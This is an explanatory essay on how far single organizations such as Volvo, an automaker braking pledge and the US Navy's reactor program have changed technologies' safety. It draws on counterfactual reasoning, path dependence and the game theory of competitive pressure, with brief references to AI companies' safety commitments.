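# How far single organizations have changed the safety of a technology

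## What it means for one organization to change a technology's safety

A technology's safety depends on the firms that build it, the people who buy it, the courts and insurers that decide who pays for accidents, and the governments that write the rules. Sometimes one party gets the credit for making the whole technology safer. Popular histories credit Volvo with the three-point seat belt, for instance, and a group of molecular biologists with pausing their own experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until they worked out precautions. Other organizations tried something similar, but competitors, customers or governments overruled them.

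When a company promises to build in a safeguard that its rivals leave out, the promise may change what the whole industry does, change only what that company sells, or only bring forward a change that a law would have forced two years later. Anyone deciding whether to trust the promise, reward it or legislate instead needs to know which. AI companies have been making promises of this sort since at least September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditions for developing and releasing its most capable models.

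### Organizations, trajectories and pressures

A *single organization* is one firm, one standards or testing body, or one research group that acts on its own decision, not under a law or an industry-wide agreement. Industry-funded bodies are borderline cases. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) crash-tests cars in the United States. Its members are insurance companies, and the head of an insurer chaired its board in 2016. It counts as a single organization because it designs its own tests and publishes its own results. Still, insurers pay out less when cars crash less, so what looks like the institute's own initiative is partly the industry protecting its financial interests.

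A technology's *safety trajectory* is the path over time of how much harm it does and which safeguards are normal in it. Harm usually falls as safeguards become normal, but it can also rise. In March 2016, twenty car makers pledged to make automatic emergency braking, which senses an imminent crash and brakes if the driver doesn't, standard on new cars in the US. At the announcement, the head of the National Safety Council said that road deaths were rising (IIHS, 2016). A safeguard that spreads while harm grows still improves the trajectory if the harm would have grown faster without it.

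*Structural pressure* is any force that no single organization controls, such as competition, customer demand, liability, law or rivalry between states. It is hard to judge how much credit a firm deserves when it acts just ahead of a law it expects. The braking pledge came close to this. The makers held more than 99 percent of the US market, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had joined IIHS six months earlier in challenging them to act. In PBS's *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022*, Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, called the long lead time "all about the auto companies saving money". Yet firms under the same pressure moved at very different speeds. By NHTSA's count, the share of Ford's vehicles meeting the pledge rose from 6 percent in 2018 to 65 percent in 2019, while General Motors' share rose from 24 to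 29 percent. The expected law explains why they all moved in the same direction. A firm that acts early deserves credit only for the time between its own change and the date the law would have required it.

### Earlier, better, longer

An organization can introduce a safeguard sooner, make it better than it would have been, or make it last. Of these effects, timing is both the easiest to quantify and the easiest to get wrong.

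Suppose a device saves 1,000 lives a year once every car has it, and one firm's decision brings it into use five years sooner than it would otherwise have come. The firm deserves credit for about 5,000 lives. After sixty years at full use the device will have saved 60,000 people, but without the firm it would have saved 55,000 by the same date. The difference is already 5,000 after ten years, and it stays the same however long the device remains in use.

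Slow adoption doesn't change the answer much. Suppose the device saves *f(t)* lives in year *t*, and without the firm it would have saved *f(t − 5)*, the same curve five years later. When the yearly differences are added up to any date, the earlier years cancel, leaving only the lives the device saved in the latest five years. That total is below 5,000 while the device is still spreading, and levels off at 5,000 once every car has it.

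The number of lives credited to the firm does depend on its rivals, though. If the firm sells a tenth of all cars, and nobody else adopts the device any sooner because of it, the firm gets credit for about 500 lives. Credit for the other 4,500 depends on rivals copying the device sooner than they would have adopted it otherwise.

The credit also depends on how likely it was that nobody else would have introduced the device for decades. If the device saves 1,000 lives a year, and there was a 90% chance that someone else would have introduced it five years later and a 10% chance that nobody would have done so for fifty years, the expected credit is 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 50,000 = 9,500 lives. More than half of that comes from the unlikely case. This is why arguments about credit depend so much on lock-in, in which early choices make one design too hard to replace even if a better one exists. Where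 lock-in is a risk, a long delay is plausible.

A head start saves a fixed number of extra lives, but the gains from improving the device or keeping it in use longer continue to grow until the industry would have caught up without the firm. If the firm's version saves 1,200 lives a year and a rival's would have saved 1,000, the firm saves an extra 200 lives for each year the industry would have kept the weaker version. If the device saves 1,000 lives a year and the industry would have dropped it after ten years, but the firm's way of introducing it keeps it in use for thirty, the firm saves an extra 20,000 lives.

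The braking pledge is an example of the timing calculation. NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make the system standard three years sooner than regulation could. From this, IIHS calculated that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. It counted benefits only up to 2025, the earliest NHTSA thought a rule could take effect, which is the right way to make such a claim. In *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, IIHS later raised its estimate for the period to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries. Both estimates came from IIHS, a sponsor of the pledge.

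The baseline, the date when regulation would require automatic emergency braking, also moved. NHTSA issued its rule only in 2024, with a deadline of September 2029, and in November 2026 it proposed delaying that deadline to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). By then, all twenty automakers had met their pledge, including its last part, on heavier pickups and vans, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The pledge's target date for lighter vehicles was September 2022, so its head start over regulation now looks like nine years instead of three.

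Nine is too generous an estimate, because the rule requires more than the pledge did. A car could pass the pledge's braking test by slowing by 10 miles per hour in a trial run at 12 or 25. The rule also covers pedestrians, and speeds of up to 90 miles per hour toward a vehicle ahead. The pledge therefore gave drivers a weaker safeguard earlier, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether it also delayed the stronger one by making rule-making less urgent.

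### Reasoning about what did not happen

Every number above depends on a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if the organization had not acted. Even "Volvo made cars safer" contains one, since it implies that cars would otherwise have been less safe. Some historians reject such claims; E. H. Carr dismissed them as parlour games. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since the strength of both depends on their assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence.

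Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that without experiments there are only two ways to test whether one thing caused another. An analyst can imagine the cause absent and ask what would have followed, or can look for real cases that are similar except that the cause is missing. Both methods add cases, because a study with too few can't support a causal conclusion. A study's degrees of freedom are its number of cases minus its number of explanatory variables minus one, so a study of one safeguard, with one pioneering firm as the explanatory variable, has minus one.

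Without rules, people will invent whichever imagined cases suit them. The usual starting point is the list of six rules in Tetlock and Belkin's 1996 volume *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. The first three are to specify exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow, to keep the assumptions consistent with one another, and to rewrite as little history as possible. The other three are that the generalizations linking the change to its result should agree with established theory, agree with statistics, and have implications that someone can check elsewhere.

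The hardest part of describing what would have happened without an organization is keeping the account consistent. The standard example is Robert Fogel's study of how the American economy would have grown without railroads. Fogel supposed that the car might have arrived sooner, and Jon Elster objected that any theory of invention strong enough to predict early cars would also predict railroads. The same objection can apply to claims about safety. Anyone who argues that customer demand would have pushed rivals to fit a device within five years has to explain why it would not have pushed the pioneer to do the same.

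Virmajoki, in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), thinks this asks too much, and that seems right. One can remove a single decision, leave the customers as they were, and consider what the rivals would do next. A narrower test survives from the objection, called *cotenability*, which Fearon takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The test is whether removing the decision would also have changed something else that affects the result. For the braking pledge, it quite possibly would have. Without the pledge, NHTSA might have started on a rule in 2016, which would shrink the three-year head start.

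Fearon expects small causes, such as particular policy decisions, to pass this test more easily than big ones such as nationalism. This helps the study of single organizations, where the cause is often one decision by one board. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, adds that imagining leaders choosing an option they nearly chose requires changing little of history, but much more has to change if they rejected it because they thought its costs exceeded its benefits. Car makers have rejected many safeguards on those grounds.

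Levy also warns that, after a hypothetical change, later events can put history back on its old course. Many accounts treat the 1965 Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku as an important cause of the United States' escalation of the Vietnam War. McGeorge Bundy, the national security advisor, remarked that Pleikus are like streetcars, because if you miss one, another comes along. Similarly, if one organization hadn't introduced a safeguard, a rival's version or a government rule could have followed, and the timing calculation counts the years until then. Sometimes the delay is close to zero. Levy cites Frank Harvey's study of a hypothetical Al Gore presidency. It is easy to imagine Gore as president, but the study concluded that he too would probably have gone to war in Iraq.

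People's existing beliefs can bias their judgment of what would have happened without a particular organization. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that professional observers of world politics rejected claims that events nearly went the other way when those claims undermined their preferred view of the past. Similarly, someone who thinks markets decide everything is likely to conclude that another organization would soon have made the same change.

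### Documents and comparison groups

Archives can narrow the range of plausible stories. *Process tracing* means going through the record of a single case for evidence that would tell one explanation from another. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such evidence by whether a hypothesis needs it in order to survive and whether it is enough to establish the hypothesis. Here are the four resulting tests, applied to the claim that rivals adopted a safeguard because a pioneer did:

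| Test | Example of evidence | If it holds | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | Rivals adopted the device soon after the pioneer | Claim gains a little | Claim loses a little |
| Hoop | Rivals knew of the pioneer's device when they decided | Claim survives | Claim fails |
| Smoking gun | A rival's minutes give the pioneer's device as the reason | Claim confirmed | Claim somewhat weaker |
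| Doubly decisive | Full records trace every rival's decision to the pioneer | Claim confirmed, other explanations out | Claim fails |

Company histories mostly offer straw-in-the-wind evidence. "We introduced it, and within ten years everyone had it" is consistent both with the pioneer leading the industry and with everyone responding to the same coming law. Collier warns against taking the categories too rigidly, and a 2019 addendum to the article points out that competing explanations need not exclude each other. For example, a pioneer may show that a device works and so make it easier for a government to require it.

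The other approach is to find a group that the organization did not affect. If injuries fall by 30 percent among cars that a new crash test covers, and by 20 percent over the same years among similar cars that it doesn't, then by this comparison the test accounts for at most about 10 percentage points of the drop. When a test covers only one side of a car, the other side can serve as the comparison. In any such comparison, the groups may differ in some other way that matters. Experiments address this with random assignment, but nobody assigns safety policies to car makers at random. If untested makers copy the tested ones, the gap between them narrows and the comparison understates the test's effect. If an organization changed its whole industry, there is no unaffected group to compare.

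### Which cases get remembered

Even with perfect methods, researchers would be working from a skewed record. Anniversaries, museum displays and press offices keep famous successes in public view. A firm that fitted a safeguard, lost sales and dropped it has no reason to publicize the episode, and a warning that nobody heeded may survive only in unpublished files. Firms also write much of their own history, and they rarely say much about a rival that was a year behind them.

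Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly this can mislead. Scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all of them repressed organized labor, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries on labor repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In the wider sample, which included slow-growing countries that repressed labor just as often, it accounted for 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

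The same problem arises with bold firms as with labor repression. A bold firm may have been behind every celebrated safeguard, but also behind just as many forgotten ones. Checking this would require a list of every organization that tried to go beyond what was required of it, and no such list exists. The problem is partly mitigated by how the outcome is defined, which *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes is often what disputes about the bias come down to. Fame selects for safeguards that became standard, but much less neatly for those that became standard *sooner because of one organization*, so a famous case can still turn out to be one where the organization hardly mattered.

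The cases of cars, aircraft, encryption, recombinant DNA and nuclear fission were hand-picked, so counting their successes and failures doesn't give the odds that the next company's promise will change its industry. One well-documented success is still enough to refute the claim that competition always wins. The cases also include failures, and comparing a success with a failure in similar circumstances gives some idea of what the success needed.

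## The case that one organization can redirect a technology

Economists have a theory that one early decision can determine what everyone else buys for decades. If the theory is right, an organization's influence depends less on its size than on when it acts, and a small effort in a technology's first years can achieve what even heavy spending can't achieve later.

### Path dependence

The economic historian Paul David made the theory of path dependence famous with the story of the typewriter keyboard in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He called a sequence of economic changes *path-dependent* if much earlier events, including accidents, can have an important influence on its outcome.

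Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years rearranging the keys of an early typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington, the arms maker, took on the machine in 1873 and finished the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals were soon selling typewriters with no typebars to jam. Some of these had the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typebar-free machines began offering QWERTY as well.

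David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and suited Remington's keyboard from the start. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine. As offices bought more QWERTY machines, more typists had reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy the machines. Changing a machine's keyboard was cheaper than retraining typists, so other manufacturers switched to QWERTY. David calls these conditions technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversibility of investment, and where they hold, a small early lead can end in lock-in.

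A nuclear reactor meets all three conditions because it needs matching fuel plants, trained operators and regulators who understand it. A seat belt mostly doesn't, since a car maker can add one to almost any car. Lock-in is therefore more plausible for a technology's basic design than for a device added to it.

### How one buyer can settle the outcome

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned the idea into a simple model, first in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and then in a much-cited 1989 article. He opens with the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it, even if the other side is better.

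In the model, two new designs, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Suppose half of all buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.1 to its value for everyone who comes later, perhaps because engineers learn from use. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, take whichever design is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Here is what a buyer who naturally prefers B would do:

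| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | B |
| 15 | 5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | B |
| 30 | 10 | 11.0 | 11.0 | Either |
| 31 | 10 | 11.1 | 11.0 | A |
| 100 | 20 | 18.0 | 12.0 | A |

The tipping point is a lead of 20 adopters, which is the strength of this buyer's preference (2) divided by the value each adopter adds (0.1). Once A leads by more than 20, even people who prefer B choose A, so A's lead keeps growing and B makes no more sales.

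Each new buyer is equally likely to move the lead one step in either direction until one design is 21 units ahead, assuming that indifferent buyers follow their natural preference. From an even start, reaching that lead takes 441 buyers on average, and each design has a 50 percent chance of winning. If A already leads by *x* units, its chance is (*x* + 21)/42. An organization that buys 10 units of A before anyone else arrives therefore raises A's chance to about 74 percent. Buying 21 units makes A's victory certain, however many buyers follow.

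Arthur advised a government with a favorite design to tilt the market toward it at the outset, and the same arithmetic applies to anyone with money to spend. Suppose someone wants technology B to beat technology A, and pays each buyer who would otherwise choose A just enough to choose B. From an even start, B locks in after 21 buyers, at an expected total cost of about 10.5, roughly what one unit is worth to one buyer. Once A leads by 80, the same plan takes 101 buyers and costs about 344. Small subsidies achieve nothing at that stage. For example, if A has 100 adopters and B has 20, a subsidy of 5 per unit of B would not change any buyer's choice.

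The model is simplified in that nobody owns A or B, sets prices or looks ahead. Its "small events" are also accidents, whereas a company adopts a safety policy on purpose. Arthur later applied the idea to firms. According to the summary on the Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur*, a company that gets ahead "by chance or clever strategy" can lock in a market without being the best. Arthur and David both thought that expectations could have the same effect. If enough people believe that a design will prevail, they choose it, and it does. A respected organization might therefore tip a market by announcing a choice that everyone finds credible, without buying much.

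In the model, safety matters only as much as buyers care about it. An early buyer can lock in a dangerous design as easily as a safe one, and may not know which it has chosen.

### The Navy's reactor

The US Navy is the standard example of a large early buyer. In 1947 it had no formal requirement or budget for a nuclear submarine. That December, Admiral Chester Nimitz, the head of the Navy, signed a letter drafted by Captain Hyman Rickover saying that the Navy should pursue one by the mid-1950s, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense think tank. Few others were in a hurry. General Electric gave low priority to its contract to explore a reactor for a destroyer, and the rest of the Navy had plans for submarine propulsion that would have taken decades, as Yang recounts in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*.

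Rickover's submarine used a pressurized-water reactor. Ordinary water, which engineers call light water as opposed to the heavy water in some other reactors, carries heat away from the core and slows the neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going. High pressure stops it from boiling. Such a reactor is compact enough for a submarine, and engineers already knew how to handle water. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955.

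By then the government also wanted a civilian power plant, and the quickest way to get one was to have Rickover's team adapt a reactor designed for an aircraft carrier. The plant, in Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was running less than four years after construction began. Milton Shaw, who led the team, took charge of federal reactor development in 1964, and companies entering the business extended the Navy's design, as Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes.

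Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) presents this history as a real case of Arthur's model. Light water dominated the market for power reactors despite its reputation as an inferior technology. Cowan attributed its dominance largely to the Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily. By the time other designs were ready to compete, light water was too far ahead.

The effect on safety is harder to judge. A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a light-water reactor loses its cooling for long enough, the fuel melts, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011. Some other designs rely more on *passive* safety features, which work through natural forces such as gravity instead of pumps, though designers can also build these into light-water reactors. The essay *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that light water's dominance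 blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. In a review of reactor concepts, the National Academies expected substantial improvements from designs that put safety first, but warned that hopes of "idiot-proof" technology might be poorly founded. The worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened in a Soviet design that used graphite, not water, to slow its neutrons. The Navy's choice probably affected which kinds of accident became likely, but nobody knows whether it made nuclear power more dangerous overall, because that depends on how rival designs would have performed after decades of heavy use.

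The lock-in may also have hurt the industry. Bupp and Derian, two analysts who had watched the industry from the inside, thought the focus on light water was a major reason for its decline. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, which discusses their book, points out that American orders dried up five years before Three Mile Island, so the accident can't explain the decline.

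Rickover's personal share of the credit is uncertain too. What Is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* says that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, not the Navy, built the first reactor that used water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons, but it also calls Rickover's influence on the commercial industry impossible to overstate. His clearest contribution was urgency. The Navy is an odd example of a single organization, because it was part of the government and spent public money. A private firm in the same role would have to find customers for its first 21 units.

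### Cheaper ways to have influence

Few organizations can buy a fleet of reactors, but there are other ways to influence a technology, and most don't depend on lock-in.

One way an organization can redirect a technology is to build a safeguard and show that it works. Rivals who doubted it then know its cost and failure rate and have a working example to copy. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) discusses a similar process that Cowan modeled in 1991, in which each trial of an unproven technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. A design that someone has already tried may therefore attract more trials. The Shippingport nuclear plant did this for light-water reactors. A demonstration can also backfire, since an expensive failure may put a whole industry off an idea.

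An organization can also spread a design by giving it away. Before Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975, it offered the format to its competitors Matsushita and JVC and showed them the technical details, including a recording advance that reduced interference between neighboring tracks. When the companies compared machines a year later, JVC's VHS recorder dealt with the interference in much the same way, and someone from Sony called it a copy of Betamax. VHS went on to take the market, which was a disaster for Sony. But a firm that shares a safeguard, as Volvo did by letting rivals use its seat belt patent for free, can get it into everyone's products even if those rivals outsell it.

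Changing what users get by default can take even fewer resources. David noted in 1985 that the Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch to the Dvorak keyboard, a rival to QWERTY. Apple advertised typing speeds 20 to 40 percent higher, but David doubted that many people would use the switch. Making Dvorak the default would have forced typists to relearn how to type. Defaults work best when users have nothing to learn, as when a website encrypts its traffic automatically. They can also last a long time because people plan around them. David (1994) argued in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?* that shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone in charge.

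A government can move everyone at once, which no small subsidy in Arthur's model can do. Sweden, for example, moved all its drivers from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in September 1967. But regulators often need something to copy. To require a safeguard, they need a definition, a test and some evidence that firms can comply, and an organization that has already worked these out can help them act sooner. Anthropic's hope that its safety policies would start a "race to the top" relies partly on regulators copying those policies.

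### Do real markets lock in bad designs?

Liebowitz and Margolis are the theory's best-known critics. They accept that the past affects the present, and that a choice can turn out badly even if nobody could have known better at the time. But they think a market has failed only if it settled on the worse option when people knew, or could have known, of a better one that was worth its cost. They found no convincing documented case of this.

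They also argue that markets can correct it. If B will eventually be worth more than A, whoever owns B can subsidize early buyers and earn the money back from later ones. B's owner can also outbid A's because B has more to earn. Buyers who foresee that B will be worth more may choose it even without a subsidy.

Their main example is the video recorder. Sony had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years, which in Arthur's model might have been enough to lock in Betamax. But JVC had chosen a larger cassette, which held more tape. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Beta in the United States. By 1983 Beta's share of world sales had fallen to 12 percent. Of four *Consumer Reports* reviews, two found that VHS had the better picture, one preferred Beta and one found no difference, though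 some people remember Beta as the better format. Hossain and Morgan likewise found no case of people staying with an inferior product in laboratory market experiments they ran in 2009, according to Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

The QWERTY keyboard example is still disputed, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory to test stories about the layout's origins and found strong support for David's and Arthur's arguments. Yet Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for entrenching two misconceptions about the layout.

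The critics' remedy looks weak for safety, though. The owner of a better video format can charge the people who use it, but the owner of a safer reactor can't easily charge the people who live downwind, so it has less money to outbid a rival. The critics' finding may also not apply to reactor development in the 1950s, which was hardly a private market. In *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit the finding to private markets and add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

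Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether markets make avoidable mistakes, which is a different question from whether one organization can redirect a technology. An organization can do that without any such mistake, either because the alternatives were equally good or because nobody could tell at the time which was better. If the Navy reasonably chose light water and a better design turned up later, Liebowitz and Margolis would see no market failure, but the Navy would still have changed what the world built. Their history of Betamax does damage the theory, because it suggests that even a long head start can disappear once buyers care enough about a difference.

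### Evidence that would count against the view

If people a pioneer couldn't influence arrive at the same design, the pioneer probably just got there sooner. Reactors offer some evidence of this. The Soviet Union, where Rickover had no say, also used pressurized water in most of its nuclear submarines and later in many of its power stations. That weakens the case that Rickover redirected reactor technology more than the case that navies did, since Soviet designers also needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine.

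Company records could be stronger evidence against Cowan's explanation, which requires that American utilities and manufacturers favored light water because the Navy had already developed it. The explanation would fail if the records showed that these companies would have chosen light water on cost alone. Similarly, minutes showing that rivals had decided to adopt a safeguard before the pioneer did would refute the claim that the pioneer led them to adopt it.

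If latecomers often succeeded without much help, that would also count against a theory of lock-in. France abandoned its own gas-cooled reactors for American-style light-water reactors around 1970, as one would expect from the theory. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors, so light water's lead did not stop a government willing to pay for something else.

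## The case that competition, demand and government decide

People who doubt that single organizations matter much think that competition, customers and governments decide what becomes normal. They think that if one organization hadn't acted, another would soon have done much the same, so a pioneer mostly changes when something happens. They would expect, for example, that Soviet engineers could put pressurized-water reactors into their submarines without any help from Rickover, as they did.

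### Inventions that arrived more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. The list also includes the typewriter, with Sholes as one of three claimants. If several people reach the same result independently, the result didn't depend on any one of them.

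The sociologist Robert Merton built a theory on cases like these. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He had gone further in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, with the hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person made. Nobody has a reason to find a result again once everyone knows it, which would explain why some discoveries were made only once.

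The hypothesis is hard to refute because a lone discovery never counts against it. The work of the physicist Henry Cavendish comes closer to a test, since many of his discoveries stayed unknown after his death and other scientists made them anyway.

In a newer and much larger study, *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new work and stopped citing the old. They found that breakthroughs tend to be made independently by more than one discoverer, as Merton said. But a few breakthroughs had very many discoverers, which doesn't fit the Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counts of independent random events) in Merton's model.

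Even if most discoveries are made several times, a large minority could still be ones that would not have been made without one particular team. Suppose that, on average, two other teams would have made a discovery if the first team hadn't. If the number of other teams follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that there were none is e⁻², or about 14 percent. Now suppose that half of all discoveries had an average of 3.8 other teams and half had an average of 0.2. The average is still two, but the chance that nobody else would have made a given discovery rises to 42 percent.

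The dates on Ogburn and Thomas's list are more useful than its length for judging a pioneer's effect. Without the first discoverer, the world would have waited for the idea at most until the second one found it. For the telephone, that gap was a few hours. Joseph Lister worked out how to keep germs out of wounds in 1867, four years before Guérin did. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, from 1865, were not rediscovered until 1900. All of these count as multiples, but a four-year delay in safer surgery would have affected many patients. Mendel's case also shows that an idea can go almost unused for decades, and most of the benefit of a safeguard comes from its use.

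More seriously, the argument doesn't show that safeguards arrive together with the inventions they protect people from. Surgeons had been operating for centuries before Lister introduced antiseptic surgery. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that seat belts don't require engines. Someone could have invented them before the car, yet drivers waited decades for them.

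Merton's own conditions suggest why, since the knowledge existed but few people were paying attention to the problem. Where many people work on protection, several can invent the same safeguard independently, as researchers in British intelligence and at American universities did with public-key encryption. An organization that puts people to work on a neglected hazard may therefore change more than one that takes up a problem many others are already working on, even if its work is less brilliant.

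### Competition against those who hold back

Whether an invention is bound to appear is a separate question from whether people can decline to use it. Dafoe's article "On Technological Determinism" (2015) gives a reason to think they can't decline for long. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than anyone's choices do. Many historians use the term as an insult, because only people make decisions. In Dafoe's version, people do make the decisions, but under competitive pressure. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology "merely opens the door", and that military and economic competition forces people through. A group that adopts a useful technology gains wealth or military strength, and other groups must then copy it or lose resources to that group.

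This sort of selection doesn't need many companies to lose to their competitors. Aircraft designers can learn that a wing is bad by testing it in a wind tunnel, without crashing a plane. Similarly, a company's board can drop a safeguard because it expects to lose sales, long before it loses any. In the minutes, the decision would look like the board's free choice, even though competition had left it few options.

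Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Dafoe writes that the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, which helped to preserve a society with the samurai at the top. This arrangement lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about 15 years the old order had fallen, and Japan set out to learn all of the West's industrial techniques.

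Britain's electricity supply is a less violent example, and historians can interpret it in two ways. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes greater London early in the twentieth century, which had 65 electrical utilities and ten different frequencies while Chicago had a single system and much cheaper power. British engineers were as good as anyone's, but a series of laws, beginning in 1882, protected the authority of parishes and other local governments and so kept suppliers from expanding across their boundaries. Hughes took this as proof that politics shapes technology. Dafoe adds that the pressure of war later made local supply too costly, and Britain moved to a national grid.

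Individual choices seem to matter more over short periods, and larger forces over long ones. Dafoe has noticed that scholars who study individual decisions usually conclude that people's choices matter, while those who study centuries usually conclude that larger forces do. A safeguard's history typically runs for a few decades, so competition has time to influence the outcome but not to determine it completely.

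People also easily overestimate how fast selection works. If competition took 200 years to remove a safeguard, most people would call that safeguard a triumph. The sea protected Japan, as the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out, and a country on the open steppe could not have waited so long. Patents, loyal customers or high profits can protect firms in a similar way. Selection also acts on the whole firm, not on each of its decisions, so a car maker that spends $50 more per car on a safeguard can stay in business if its engines cost $100 less to build than its rivals'.

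Selection can also favor care, if accidents drive customers away. Dafoe applies this to AI assistants, which would be poor products if they didn't do what users wanted. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dafoe guesses that without any investment in safety, the method might have come two years later, once the market demanded it. If so, those researchers deserve less credit, but the market supplies some safety by itself. Dafoe still favors investing in safety, and suggests concentrating on work that the market wouldn't pay for in time.

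### Why two firms may both skip care

Whether the market supplies enough safety depends on who pays for it and who benefits. Suppose two firms sell similar products. Each earns 10, and taking care costs a firm 2. If only one takes care, the careless firm can sell more cheaply or launch sooner, and takes 4 in profit from its rival. Each careless firm also causes accidents that cost it and its rival 2.5 each, perhaps because the public stops trusting the product.

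The table gives the profits of firm A and then firm B. The last two columns change one rule each.

| A's choice | B's choice | Original rules | Each careless firm pays a penalty of 4 | Customers move 4 of profit to the careful firm instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | Care | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| No care | Care | 11.5, 1.5 | 7.5, 1.5 | 3.5, 9.5 |
| Care | No care | 1.5, 11.5 | 1.5, 7.5 | 9.5, 3.5 |
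| No care | No care | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |

Under the original rules, A earns 3.5 more by skipping care, whatever B does. If B takes care, A earns 11.5 by skipping it and 8 by taking it. If B skips care, A earns 5 by skipping it too and 1.5 by taking it. The same is true for B, so both skip care and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had taken care. This is a collective action problem, and it can arise even when both firms are well-meaning and intelligent.

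A can't solve this problem by committing alone. If A promises to take care whatever happens, B still earns more by being careless, and A is left with 1.5. The promise halves the number of careless firms, but at A's expense, and its investors may not accept the lower earnings for long. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2026 about how much to promise without its rivals.

A conditional commitment can work better. If B believes that A will take care only as long as B does, B is choosing between 8 and 5, and takes care. But A can respond only after it notices that B has been careless. Suppose the firms make this choice once a year, and A responds to one careless year by skipping care forever. B then gains 3.5 in the year it cheats and loses 3 in every later year. Cheating leaves B worse off as long as B values next year's profit at more than about 54 percent of this year's. A firm that expects to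 win the whole market this year, or to go bankrupt, may value next year's profit less than that.

With a penalty of 4 for skipping care, each firm does best by taking care, whatever its rival does. If B takes care, A earns 8 by doing the same and 7.5 by skipping it, and if B doesn't, A earns 1.5 with care and 1 without. Any penalty above 3.5 would have the same effect. A court or a regulator can impose one, which is why people who hold this view give governments so much of the credit for safety. But governments also compete, and if two countries each fear that strict rules would send an industry to the other, both may choose weak penalties for the same reason that the firms skipped care.

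Customers can give firms a reason to take care without any law. If they prefer the safer product, so that the 4 of profit moves to the careful firm, taking care raises A's earnings from 3.5 to 8 when B also takes care, and from 5 to 9.5 when B doesn't. Care would be profitable in this market even if customers were indifferent, because a careless firm saves 2 but loses 2.5 through its own accidents. The original result came entirely from the 4 of profit that the careful firm lost to its rival.

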